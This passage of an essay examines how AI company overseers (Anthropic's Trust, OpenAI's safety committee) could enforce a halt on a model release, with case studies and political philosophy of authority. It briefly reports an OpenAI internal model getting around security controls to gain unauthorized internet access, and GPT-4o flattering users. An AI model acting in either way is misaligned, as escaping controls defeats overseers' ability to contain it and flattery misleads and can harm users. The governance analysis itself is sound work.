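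Two people have seats that reduce this conflict. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer, so he can hear executives explain a launch without having approved it himself. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee mentioned earlier, had left the Trust for the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. His appointment gives the Foundation some of the technical standing that Mowshowitz thought the Trust lacked, but two directors cannot outvote the rest of a board.

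Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the committee has ever stopped or delayed a release. Aprill pointed out that companies do not have to disclose much about how they are run, and a committee that sent a model back for more testing would have little reason to announce it. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 at the government's request, so that release is not an example of the committee delaying one.

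Fortune reports that Fried does not think the restructuring solved the underlying problem. It did give the overseers outside backing, which the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lacked. The committee's power is now set out in a memorandum agreed with an attorney general, who could presumably go to court if OpenAI ignored it. Because an attorney general cannot make engineers want to stay, the memorandum did much less to secure employees' endorsement of the overseers.

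### A model withheld against the staff's wishes

Suppose one of these companies has finished a model that passes the company's safety tests and would earn billions of dollars. The trustees believe the tests missed a serious danger and want to block the model's release. Most of the staff think the tests were good enough and want to go ahead.

At Anthropic, the trustees would begin by asking their directors to raise the matter. If all four agreed, they could win a board vote four to three and instruct management to withhold the model. If one of the four seats were empty, the vote could be tied, and Amodei would decide under the rules in force before the share sale. If a director refused, the trustees could replace that person, but finding a respected replacement during a public dispute would take time, and the model might be on sale before the new director took office.

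At OpenAI, the committee could order the halt itself, without a vote by the commercial board or the full Foundation board. If Altman refused, though, the committee would need the Foundation to use its power over the commercial company's directors, and would need those directors to discipline or dismiss him. Many of the people involved would be judging their own earlier decisions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
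|---|---|---|
| Who can order the halt | The board of directors, if the Trust's directors have a majority | The Safety and Security Committee |
| Who must carry it out | Amodei, other executives and staff | Altman, other executives and staff |
| What happens if executives refuse | The board can replace them, and the Trust can replace its four directors | The Foundation can replace the commercial directors, who can replace executives |
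| Who can formally reverse it | The board; by Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees can overrule the Trust | The committee, and probably the Foundation's board by changing the committee |
| How staff can resist | Voting with the founders, or threatening to leave | Threatening to leave |

In both companies, the first stage favors the overseer more than dismissing a chief executive does. Employees can obey the order not to release the model by carrying on with their other work, and they do not have to accept a new leader. To defy it, many people would have to put the model into the company's products, set prices, tell customers and keep the computers running, while knowing that the board had forbidden it. Each of them would need a reason for taking part that they could give in public.

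The advantage would wear off. If a competitor released a similar model two months later and nothing terrible happened, employees would start to think the trustees had been wrong, and some would leave for the competitor. Executives could also comply with the letter of the order while planning to release a slightly different model under another name, and trustees who meet occasionally might not notice. The trustees would be in the most danger if an executive openly refused the order. They would have to dismiss the executive or back down, and the dispute would grow from one model to who should lead the company.

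The outcome at Anthropic would depend largely on the founders. They might agree with the trustees, since Amodei delayed the training of the company's next model in November 2026. In that case, unhappy employees could not overrule the Trust and could only threaten to resign. If the founders opposed the halt, they could ask employees to help them overrule the trustees, and in this example most employees would be willing. If the founders were evenly divided, their special share would follow the public's votes on general matters. Investors would then have far more influence than the structure normally allows, though still not over the four seats that the Trust fills.

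According to the filing that Lichtenberg quotes, ordinary stockholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon and Google together held about 28% of Anthropic's stock after the offering, but their shares do not vote on general matters, so almost all of their influence comes from contracts. Suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

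If angry investors sold their shares, they would also do less immediate damage than before November. Anthropic loses no cash when one investor sells to another. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales and had about $70.7 billion in contractual payments due in the year from the end of September 2026, so it could probably afford to delay one model. But its longer-term commitments came to about $900 billion, and it will need a lot of revenue to meet them. A falling share price would also make employees, whose cooperation the trustees would need, poorer on paper within hours of the announcement.

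OpenAI's committee would start with a clearer right to order a halt, and staff there have no formal way to overrule it. If most of the staff threatened to leave, though, the Foundation's directors would have to choose between supporting Kolter's committee and saving the company, and many of them would be responsible for the company too. The attorney general could insist on the committee's legal rights, but staff might leave before a court ruled. The committee could probably enforce a short halt, especially if it could publish its reason, but a year-long halt while rivals sold similar products would need much more support than the memorandum provides.

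The Trust could probably hold out about as long against the staff alone, but it seems likely to lose to the founders and staff together.

### Power that nobody has used

Defenders of these structures can answer that such a confrontation is unlikely, because overseers influence executives without giving orders. A chief executive who expects the trustees to object to a plan will drop it or fix the problem before they hear of it. On this view, a strong overseer would have few recorded interventions.

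Whether trustees can deter executives depends on what the executives believe. Suppose an executive would gain as much from a successful release as they would lose from a public defeat by the trustees. The executive will then go ahead unless the chance of defeat is more than half. That chance is the probability that the trustees object, multiplied by the probability that their objection holds. With invented probabilities of 0.9 for an objection and 0.3 for its holding, the chance of defeat is 0.27. If the trustees were certain to object, it would rise only to 0.30. The executive's decision therefore depends much more on whether the executive expects an objection to hold than on how strict the trustees are.

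The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 probably weakened belief throughout the industry that a board can enforce its decisions. Executives saw that a board with undisputed legal power could be forced to back down within five days. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publicly showing that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Even a powerless overseer could have a record free of open conflict, so outsiders can't infer from such a record that an overseer has power.

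The public record of the Trust's decisions does not settle the question either. It consists mostly of appointments, such as Narasimhan's in April 2026, and appointing a director whom management welcomes does not test the Trust's power. The months without a replacement for Kreps are weak evidence that executives were not being closely watched. Other evidence could exist in private. Minutes might show that Anthropic changed a plan after the trustees questioned it, or that Altman held back a model because he expected Kolter to object. These would be real effects of the overseers' power, but the companies do not have to publish them.

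Trustees have good reason not to test their power on a major decision, since a defeat would show everyone how little they had, but they could learn from testing it on a smaller one. If they ordered a week's delay for an extra check on a minor release, executives would learn whether the trustees were serious, and the trustees would learn whether their orders reached the engineers. Staff would also get used to the idea that trustees they rarely see can stop their work. Barnard thought people learned an organization's purpose in this way.

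## Four other episodes at AI companies

No public record shows trustees at Anthropic or OpenAI stopping a product. Other attempts to restrain an AI company's work or take a model away from its users provide better evidence, and the table compares four of them.

| Episode | Who acted | Formal power | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ethics council, 2019 | Eight outside advisers | Could only give advice | Thousands of employees opposed one member |
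| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–24 | A research team | Had a promise of computing power but no way to enforce it | Company leaders put other work first |
| Withdrawal of GPT-4o, 2025–26 | OpenAI's executives | Controlled the product | A devoted minority of users objected |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | The chief executive | Controlled training and releases | Some staff wanted to go further, and the share price rose |

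### Google's ethics council

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company responded with a set of principles for its AI work. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, announced an outside council to advise on applying the principles. Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former American diplomat William Burns. They planned to meet four times that year to discuss subjects like facial recognition, and then publish a summary.

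The council had no power to stop a product, so its influence would have depended on its members' reputations. On 1 April a group of employees published a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", and more than 2,000 employees signed. The petitioners pointed out that AI systems already worked badly for some of the people whose rights she opposed, for example by failing to recognize transgender people. They also said that someone involved in choosing James had defended the choice as "diversity of thought".

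Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had already given up his seat. Google canceled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. The company said that "in the current environment" the council "can't function as we wanted", and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. James wrote in the Washington Post that she had wanted to help and had met with hostility.

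Google could have removed James and kept the others. But American conservatives were already accusing the company of political bias, and dismissing her would have given them a new example of it. Canceling the council let Google avoid deciding whether to dismiss her, and it hardly affected the company's business because no product depended on the council's work. The employees did not need to threaten to resign, though Google knew they could organize. About 20,000 of them had walked out the previous November over the company's handling of sexual harassment.

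The petitioners rejected the council because they thought one member was unfit to judge harm to vulnerable people. They took the risks of AI seriously and did not oppose oversight itself. A new advisory body has no legal power and people aren't used to it, so it needs them to believe that its members are worth listening to. Google might have discovered the problem by showing staff the list of names before publishing it. Giving staff a veto would have been riskier, because they could have excluded anyone likely to criticize their projects.

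### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The Superalignment team started with much better backing. OpenAI announced it on 5 July 2023, with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior researcher, as its leaders. They gave themselves four years to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than humans. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, for use over those four years.

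Such a promise matters because safety researchers need the same scarce chips that a company uses to train new models and serve customers. But OpenAI did not say how much the team would get in any one year, and a fifth of the 2023 supply would become a smaller part of the total as the company bought more chips. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests and that it never received anything close to a fifth. The promise still had three years to run, so the company could have answered that it had not yet broken it.

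On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. Three days later Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time". He said that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In reply, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

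News organizations reported on 17 May that OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. The Mendocino Voice's account of Rosie Campbell's testimony at the Musk trial gives a later date, saying she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both her team, AGI Readiness, and Superalignment. The date roughly fits AGI Readiness, whose head, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that the team was closing. Superalignment had ended months earlier, so either Campbell or the reporter probably confused the two closures.

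OpenAI let members of Campbell's team look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would allow the same kind of work, and left. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed huge amounts of computing power for its commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's leaders could reply that without revenue from products, the company could not buy chips for safety research. That argument has some force, but it can justify postponing safety research at any time, because there will always be another product to pay for.

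Leike had little leverage. Sutskever had lost his board seat after the failed dismissal of Altman, so neither of the team's leaders could raise the broken promise as a director. They could only threaten to resign. Employees had defeated the board with that threat six months earlier because nearly all of them joined in, but a few safety researchers could leave without interrupting any product. The researchers' departure also removed the people most likely to keep asking for chips.

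That same week, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Such terms can keep outsiders from learning why members of a safety team resigned.

The team lost its place at OpenAI and most of its promised resources, but some of its work continued. By the end of May, Leike had joined Anthropic to do similar research. On 28 May, OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee, which later gained the power to halt releases. Leike's public criticism may have hastened the committee's creation, though the board had other reasons to act, including the start of training on a new model.

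### GPT-4o withdrawn, restored and withdrawn again

Customers succeeded for a while where Leike had failed. OpenAI had released the model GPT-4o in May 2024, and many people came to love its warm, chatty manner, which could also be dangerous. In April 2025 the company reversed an update within days because it made the model flatter users too much. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behavior could reinforce negative emotions and encourage impulsive acts.

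On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. It presented the change as a simplification, since the new system would choose a suitable model for each question. OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as less prone to flattery, but did not give safety as its reason for removing GPT-4o.

Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 of their social media posts and found two main kinds of attachment. Some people had built their work around the model, while others treated it as a companion. Lai concluded that losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts came from people upset enough to write them, so they don't show how many users minded.

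A day after the launch, Altman said that paying subscribers could keep GPT-4o, and by 12 August they could select it again. He called the sudden removal a mistake and promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. The protesters could easily hurt OpenAI by cancelling their monthly subscriptions, which took minutes, and trying a competitor. OpenAI could also give in easily, since it only had to keep running a model it already had.

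OpenAI then restricted GPT-4o, clearly for safety reasons. In September it began sending some sensitive conversations to newer models, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. Many of the same users objected, and some felt that the company was secretly replacing a friend. OpenAI kept the practice, but users could still select GPT-4o.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used. Again it did not cite safety, but The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI officials had said in meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. The company may have had a legal reason for leaving this out of the announcement, because families suing over users' deaths could have quoted it in court.

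The figure of 0.1% makes the opposition look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% of them could be several hundred thousand people. Free users could not choose GPT-4o by then, so its share among those who could must have been higher.

The second withdrawal went ahead on schedule despite new petitions and canceled subscriptions.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
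|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Replacement | GPT-5, which many users found cold | Newer versions with adjustable warmth |
| Use of GPT-4o | Widespread | 0.1% of users a day, by OpenAI's count |
| Lawsuits blaming GPT-4o for deaths or mental harm | None widely known | At least eight |

The fall in use probably mattered most, because it left fewer people with a reason to cancel. OpenAI had helped cause that fall by limiting the model to subscribers and making its successors friendlier. The lawsuits had also made a reversal riskier. If the company had restored GPT-4o again and another user had come to harm, its lawyers would have had to explain why it brought back a model it had already retired.

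Notice may have helped less than it seems. Users used the time to save their conversations, but also to organize. Notice also did not restore their choice of model, and Lai thought the loss of that choice had set off the collective protest in August. Because OpenAI never publicly gave safety as the reason, the episode cannot show whether users would have accepted the withdrawal more readily if the company had.

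### Anthropic's delay

At Anthropic, the chief executive himself slowed the work. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay would be longer if safety progress was insufficient by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human intentions, and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. By contrast, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after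 one of its internal models got around security controls and gained unauthorized internet access.

Some news reports confused the delay with a separate decision about releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. That pause has no fixed length. The company had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

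Users had little to protest about because the training delay did not affect the Claude models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic's customers only had to wait for models they had never tried, whereas people who had relied on GPT-4o every day lost a familiar model.

The reported opinions of staff also favored caution. Six days before the announcement, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources thought AI's power was growing much faster than people's ability to control it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that some employees at the two companies wanted to stop training new models altogether. These accounts come from people willing to talk to reporters, and nobody has published a survey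 of Anthropic's staff. By contrast, Lotz describes some employees as believing that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, a belief Amodei has rejected.

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a broader but less direct sign of support. In it, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They also wrote that competition pressures each company not to slow down alone, so someone could sign the statement and still oppose a delay at a single company.

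Anthropic may have more cautious employees than its rivals because of how it recruits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the people it hired joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may give such reasons to seem like a good fit. Both are probably right about some candidates. Even insincere candidates learn before starting work that the company expects its staff to value caution, so an order to slow down should surprise them less.

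The delay also changed what some employees worked on. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Some of them may resent leaving the work they chose, but there are no reports of organized resistance. A walkout would have made little sense as a protest against the delay, because it would have held up training even longer. Employees who disagreed could still leave for a competitor.

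The shares rose 15.9% that day to close at $106.45, although investors might have been expected to object to the delay. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the shares had fallen the previous week below the $83 at which Anthropic first sold them. Investors may have been buying because of what Anthropic's models could do, not because they liked the delay. Rumors had spread over the weekend that the company had found a way to defeat encryption, and on Monday it disclosed that its unreleased models had discovered a new attack on the mathematics behind some new encryption standards.

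They may also have liked the laws that Amodei proposed in the same essay, such as mandatory testing and a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" because startups, unlike large companies, cannot afford the fixed costs. If Sacks is right, the proposals would raise the value of Anthropic's shares, though the delay might lower it.

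Angry investors could not easily have overruled Amodei, since he and his six co-founders together hold a majority of the votes on most questions. Amodei had formal control, apparent support among staff and a rising share price, while few safety overseers have even two of these.

### Critics who wanted more

The loudest objections came from people who thought Anthropic had done too little. Nolan reports that on the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build better AI. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the company over safety.

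*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used a forecasting model to estimate what Anthropic's measures and its proposed law would achieve. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the waiting periods assume that companies apply the waits throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
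| 14-day wait before a new model helps improve later ones, which Anthropic is trying | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months later; about 3.5–5 months later |

The pretraining delay has so little effect in this forecast because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Even so, the waiting period may matter much more than the delay that made the headlines, because it would change how the company works for longer.

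The mathematician Olle Häggström was not impressed by the waiting period either. In September he had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), written after he read the second essay, revises the lower speed to 85. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can set a company back significantly in a close race and still be far too short to solve the problem that worries its critics.

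Outsiders also have trouble checking that the delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter named Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for later stages of training. Another commenter thought that an employee would expose such a trick. The transfer of more than 100 people is better evidence of sincerity than the date, because a company could schedule a convenient gap in training without losing any work, but would lose work by moving senior staff.

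No outside body can hold Anthropic to the delay. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's first essay, argued that the AI industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself and observed that Amodei had not been worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale. Amodei agrees that voluntary restraint is not enough and wants Congress to give the government power to block training and releases.

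As of early December 2026, it is too soon to judge the decision. Amodei has not yet had to enforce it against anyone who badly wanted it reversed, and the first deadline comes in January. If the security work is unfinished by then and a competitor has released a stronger model, extending the delay will hurt Anthropic much more than announcing it did.

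## When an overseer is entitled to override staff and users

If Amodei extends Anthropic's training delay in January, his staff may comply because they agree with the decision, need their jobs or see their colleagues complying. None of these reasons would show that he was entitled to their obedience. Philosophers have several theories of what creates such an entitlement, but most of these theories are about states. The differences between a company and a state sometimes help an overseer's claim to obedience and sometimes don't.

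### Obeying someone who judges better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave one of the best-known answers in 1986. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes his "normal justification thesis". It holds that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the first person's orders than by weighing those reasons alone. Raz also required that the matter be one where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. For a safety overseer, the argument runs:

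1. Engineers already have a strong reason not to help release a product that will seriously harm people.
2. They would act on that reason more reliably by following the overseer's orders than by judging each release themselves.
3. On this matter, getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself.
4. So the overseer has authority over the engineers about releases.

Suppose the engineers would judge six out of ten risky releases correctly and the overseer would judge eight correctly. If the engineers obeyed only when they agreed, they would be relying on their own judgment and would still get six right. Raz therefore thought that a legitimate order replaces the reasons the authority has weighed. The engineers should obey even in the two cases where the overseer is wrong, because they cannot tell in advance which cases those are.

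Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Members no longer need to weigh the fun against the danger, since the board has done that for them. According to the Encyclopedia, a manager's order may displace an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not necessarily the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. This limit favors orders to halt a product, which seldom require anyone to do something dangerous unless people's health depends on the product.

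The second premise is the hardest to establish. An overseer who owns no shares may be better than the staff at judging whether a danger is worth the money, but worse at judging whether a test measured the danger properly. By Raz's reasoning, that overseer might be entitled to halt a release but not to tell engineers how to fix the model. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Fabienne Peter objects that political decisions often concern complex issues on which no sufficiently robust expertise exists. AI safety has the same problem, because nobody has a long record of predicting which models will cause disasters. Nobody can therefore replace the invented six and eight with real numbers.

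The third premise is weaker for users than for staff. An adult who prefers a flattering chatbot to its safer successor has some right to make that choice, even if it is a bad one. That right is weaker if the product endangers other people, or if it is damaging the user's mental health, as lawsuits over GPT-4o alleged.

### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this entitles them to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. Applied to an overseer, his objection has three steps:

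1. Authority over people who disagree needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept.
2. A reasonable person could doubt that the overseer knows best.
3. So knowing best does not give the overseer authority, even if the overseer really does know best.

Estlund would ignore objections that depend on a crazy or vicious outlook, but not those of reasonable people who are mistaken. He argues that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, that would not entitle anyone to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Likewise, wrongly thinking that a safety test was good enough does not make an engineer unreasonable.

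The economist Bryan Caplan had challenged Estlund the year before in an online debate at Cato Unbound. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he wrote that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". This counts against staff who think that 700 signatures settle a safety question. His other reply, *The Bossy Majority* (2006), helps overseers more. Caplan argued that a panel of economists that stops a majority from imposing a tariff is mainly preventing the majority from bossing consumers around. An overseer who blocks a dangerous release similarly prevents a company from imposing a risk on the public. But the staff may dispute that the risk exists, and the argument does not obviously cover orders that go beyond stopping something, such as dismissing a chief executive.

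Employees have also agreed to more than most citizens have. Estlund observes that a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's skill, whereas most people never consented to their government. An engineer who joined a company whose charter lets a board halt its products has accepted that power, at least if the company explained it. The philosopher David Hume objected to inferring consent from people's staying in a country. He compared them to someone carried aboard a ship against their will, who can escape the captain only by jumping into a stormy sea. His objection is weaker for a researcher with several job offers, who can leave much more easily.

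Consent covers only the powers people knew about. Staff who accepted a board's right to stop a dangerous model did not agree to let the board stop any model it disliked. Users' consent is weaker, because few read the terms of service and the company can usually change them.

Estlund's own model of authority is a jury. A jailer should not free a prisoner whom a properly run trial has convicted, even if the jailer correctly believes the prisoner is innocent. The verdict binds because trials tend to reach the right answer without ranking some citizens as wiser than others. An overseer can also hear evidence and answer objections before giving an order, but a board whose members choose their own successors still places a few people's judgment above everyone else's. Such a board needs the staff's agreement, or a law, to supply the part of its authority that a jury gets from neutrality.

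### Trustees, delegates and people without a vote

On 3 November 1774 the voters of Bristol elected Edmund Burke to Parliament alongside Henry Cruger, according to Bristol Ideas (2022). Cruger seemed to think that voters could give their members binding instructions. Burke rejected this in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He said that a representative should put the voters' interests before his own, but that he also owes them his judgment and betrays them if he gives it up to their opinion. Political theorists now call a representative who follows instructions a delegate and one who uses independent judgment a trustee.

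Burke acted on this view, notably over trade with Ireland, and angered his voters in Bristol so much that he withdrew from the 1780 election. His patron, Lord Rockingham, then gave him a safe seat, which he kept until he retired in 1794. The editor of Burke's *Miscellaneous Writings* thinks Burke may well have been right on the issues that lost him Bristol.

A safety board claims a trustee's freedom to ignore instructions, but Burke's voters had chosen him and could get rid of him. Staff do not choose the members of a self-selecting board, and neither does the public. Its position is more like Burke's after 1780, when he depended on a patron. The board therefore needs a different argument, based on the people it protects:

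1. A decision that puts people at serious risk should take their interests into account.
2. Staff, users and investors mostly consider their own interests, and other people at risk have no vote in the company.
3. The overseer has the job of considering those people's interests and does it reasonably well.
4. So the overseer may sometimes override staff and users on their behalf.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) supports the first two steps with an argument about states. Democratic governments answer to their own citizens and tend to disregard foreigners, so an international body that restrains them can make them behave more justly. If elected governments need such a check, a company that answers mainly to its investors needs one at least as much.

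The third step is more doubtful. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. By the same reasoning, a board needs a charter or a law to make it the public's representative, and its members' concern for the public is not enough.

The people outside the company also want different things. A patient with an untreatable disease might want the company to release a model that speeds up medical research, while a neighbor might want the release stopped. An overseer who speaks for humanity can easily listen only to those who already agree with the overseer. The danger is smallest when almost everybody wants to avoid the harm, as with mass death. An overseer has a much weaker claim to speak for outsiders on questions that divide them, such as how a chatbot should discuss politics.

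### A standard for boards that nobody elects

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a standard for judging bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which no worldwide electorate could control. They thought it a mistake to demand that such bodies be fully just, because people disagree about justice and would support none of them. Keohane explained in a lecture that he later adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and a democratic public, so applying it to a company's board is only a modest extension.

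| Criterion | What it requires | How a self-selecting safety board might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights | It punishes staff who report dangers |
| Comparative benefit | No feasible and acceptable alternative would do significantly more good | A competent public regulator could do the job better |
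| Institutional integrity | Its conduct roughly matches its own rules and goals | It stops minor products but spares the most profitable one |

An institution has a stronger claim to be obeyed the more of these criteria it meets, and the more fully it meets them. It need not meet all three if the alternatives are bad enough. At present the main alternative to a safety board is often a chief executive whom nobody inside the company can overrule, so the second criterion is easy to meet. That criterion would be harder to meet if Congress created the regulator that Amodei has asked for.

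The third criterion, that an institution do what it promises, is more demanding. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund repeatedly relaxed its lending rules for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A board that made exceptions for its company's best-selling model would have the same fault. Anthropic's trustees fell short in a milder way when they left a board seat empty for months.

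Accountability, in their account, requires standards, information about whether the institution meets them, and someone who can penalize it if it does not. The institution must also be accountable to the right people. The World Bank was highly accountable to its biggest donors, but this did little for the poor countries its decisions affected. Letting staff or investors dismiss the members of a safety board would make the same mistake, because the board would answer to the people it may have to refuse.

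A self-selecting board avoids that mistake but may end up answering to nobody. To remedy this, Buchanan and Keohane would open the institution to outsiders who are free to criticize it, including its choice of whom to answer to. A board could publish in advance its standards for halting a product, give reasons when it uses them and reply to objections. Buchanan and Keohane also want democratic governments to keep consenting to an institution. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is a modest substitute, since it involves one elected official in one state.

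### What staff are owed

Staff may object because they know something the overseer does not. The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, suggests that their numbers can make them more reliable. If 1,000 people each have a 51% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 73% of the time. If each has a 55% chance, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time.

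But if each person has a 49% chance of being right, the theorem implies that the majority will be right only about a quarter of the time. Estlund points out that people can easily do worse than a coin flip when they share a bias. Employees who own shares in their company have a common reason to think its product is safe, and they discuss it with one another, so their errors are not independent. Their opinion deserves more weight on technical questions that do not affect the share price, or when they object to a release that would make them richer.

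Staff also have a claim that does not depend on being right. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson developed it in *Private Government* (2017). In her usage, government includes any organized power over people, in a firm as much as in a state, and it is private when those who hold the power treat it as none of the governed people's business (Audioboom's *Guest Elizabeth Anderson on Private Government (Part One)* summarizes the terms). Her argument is roughly this:

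1. Employers govern their workers.
2. American law lets them do so with almost no accountability to those workers.
3. People should not have to live under power that never has to answer to them.
4. So workers are owed a say in how their employers govern them.

Anderson argues in *When the Market Was "Left"* that employers and workers may look like equals when they sign or end a contract, but that workers are deeply subordinate in between. She is answering defenders of the present system, who say that workers freely sign their contracts and can quit. AI researchers, whose employers badly want to keep them, are less subordinate than warehouse workers. But even a well-paid researcher may have no say when a board they have never met cancels their project.

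Anderson's account of pre-industrial workshops suggests another reason to listen to staff. Masters worked beside their employees, so they could not impose conditions they would not tolerate themselves. A trustee with no financial interest in a company is in nearly the opposite position. Having no shares protects the trustee's judgment from greed, but the trustee also loses nothing when a halt deprives other people of their bonuses or jobs. Staff can describe those losses, and the board should hear from them before it decides.

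None of this gives staff a veto. Philosophy Break quotes Anderson's conclusion that workers need "some kind of institutionalized voice" so that employers hear and respect their interests. She also wants them to have some autonomy at work. This gives workers a strong claim to a say over their hours, their duties and how the company monitors them. Their claim is weaker over a product's risk to strangers, who are also under the company's power and have even less say in it. A board could meet the workers' claim by giving them a hearing, a written answer and perhaps a board seat, but not a majority.

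### What users are owed

Users usually know less than staff about how a product works, but more about how losing it would affect them. People who rely on a product for work or companionship have a claim to advance notice, an explanation and time to find a replacement. They do not have a right to keep a product that endangers other people, just as a factory's customers have no right to insist that it keep polluting a river.

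When users themselves bear the risk, as many did with GPT-4o, they have some right to accept it, provided they know what it is. An overseer who suspects that the product is clouding users' judgment can reasonably restrict it for those most at risk, such as children or people in a mental health crisis, before taking it away from everyone.

### Evidence the overseer cannot publish

Suppose testers discover that a simple trick makes a model give working instructions for a biological weapon. The overseer halts the model, but publishing the evidence would reveal the trick to anyone with a copy of the model. If the overseer withholds the evidence, staff and users have only its word that the danger is real. The OpenAI board's silence in 2023 was easier to criticize, because its evidence concerned an executive's honesty and would not have helped anyone build a weapon.

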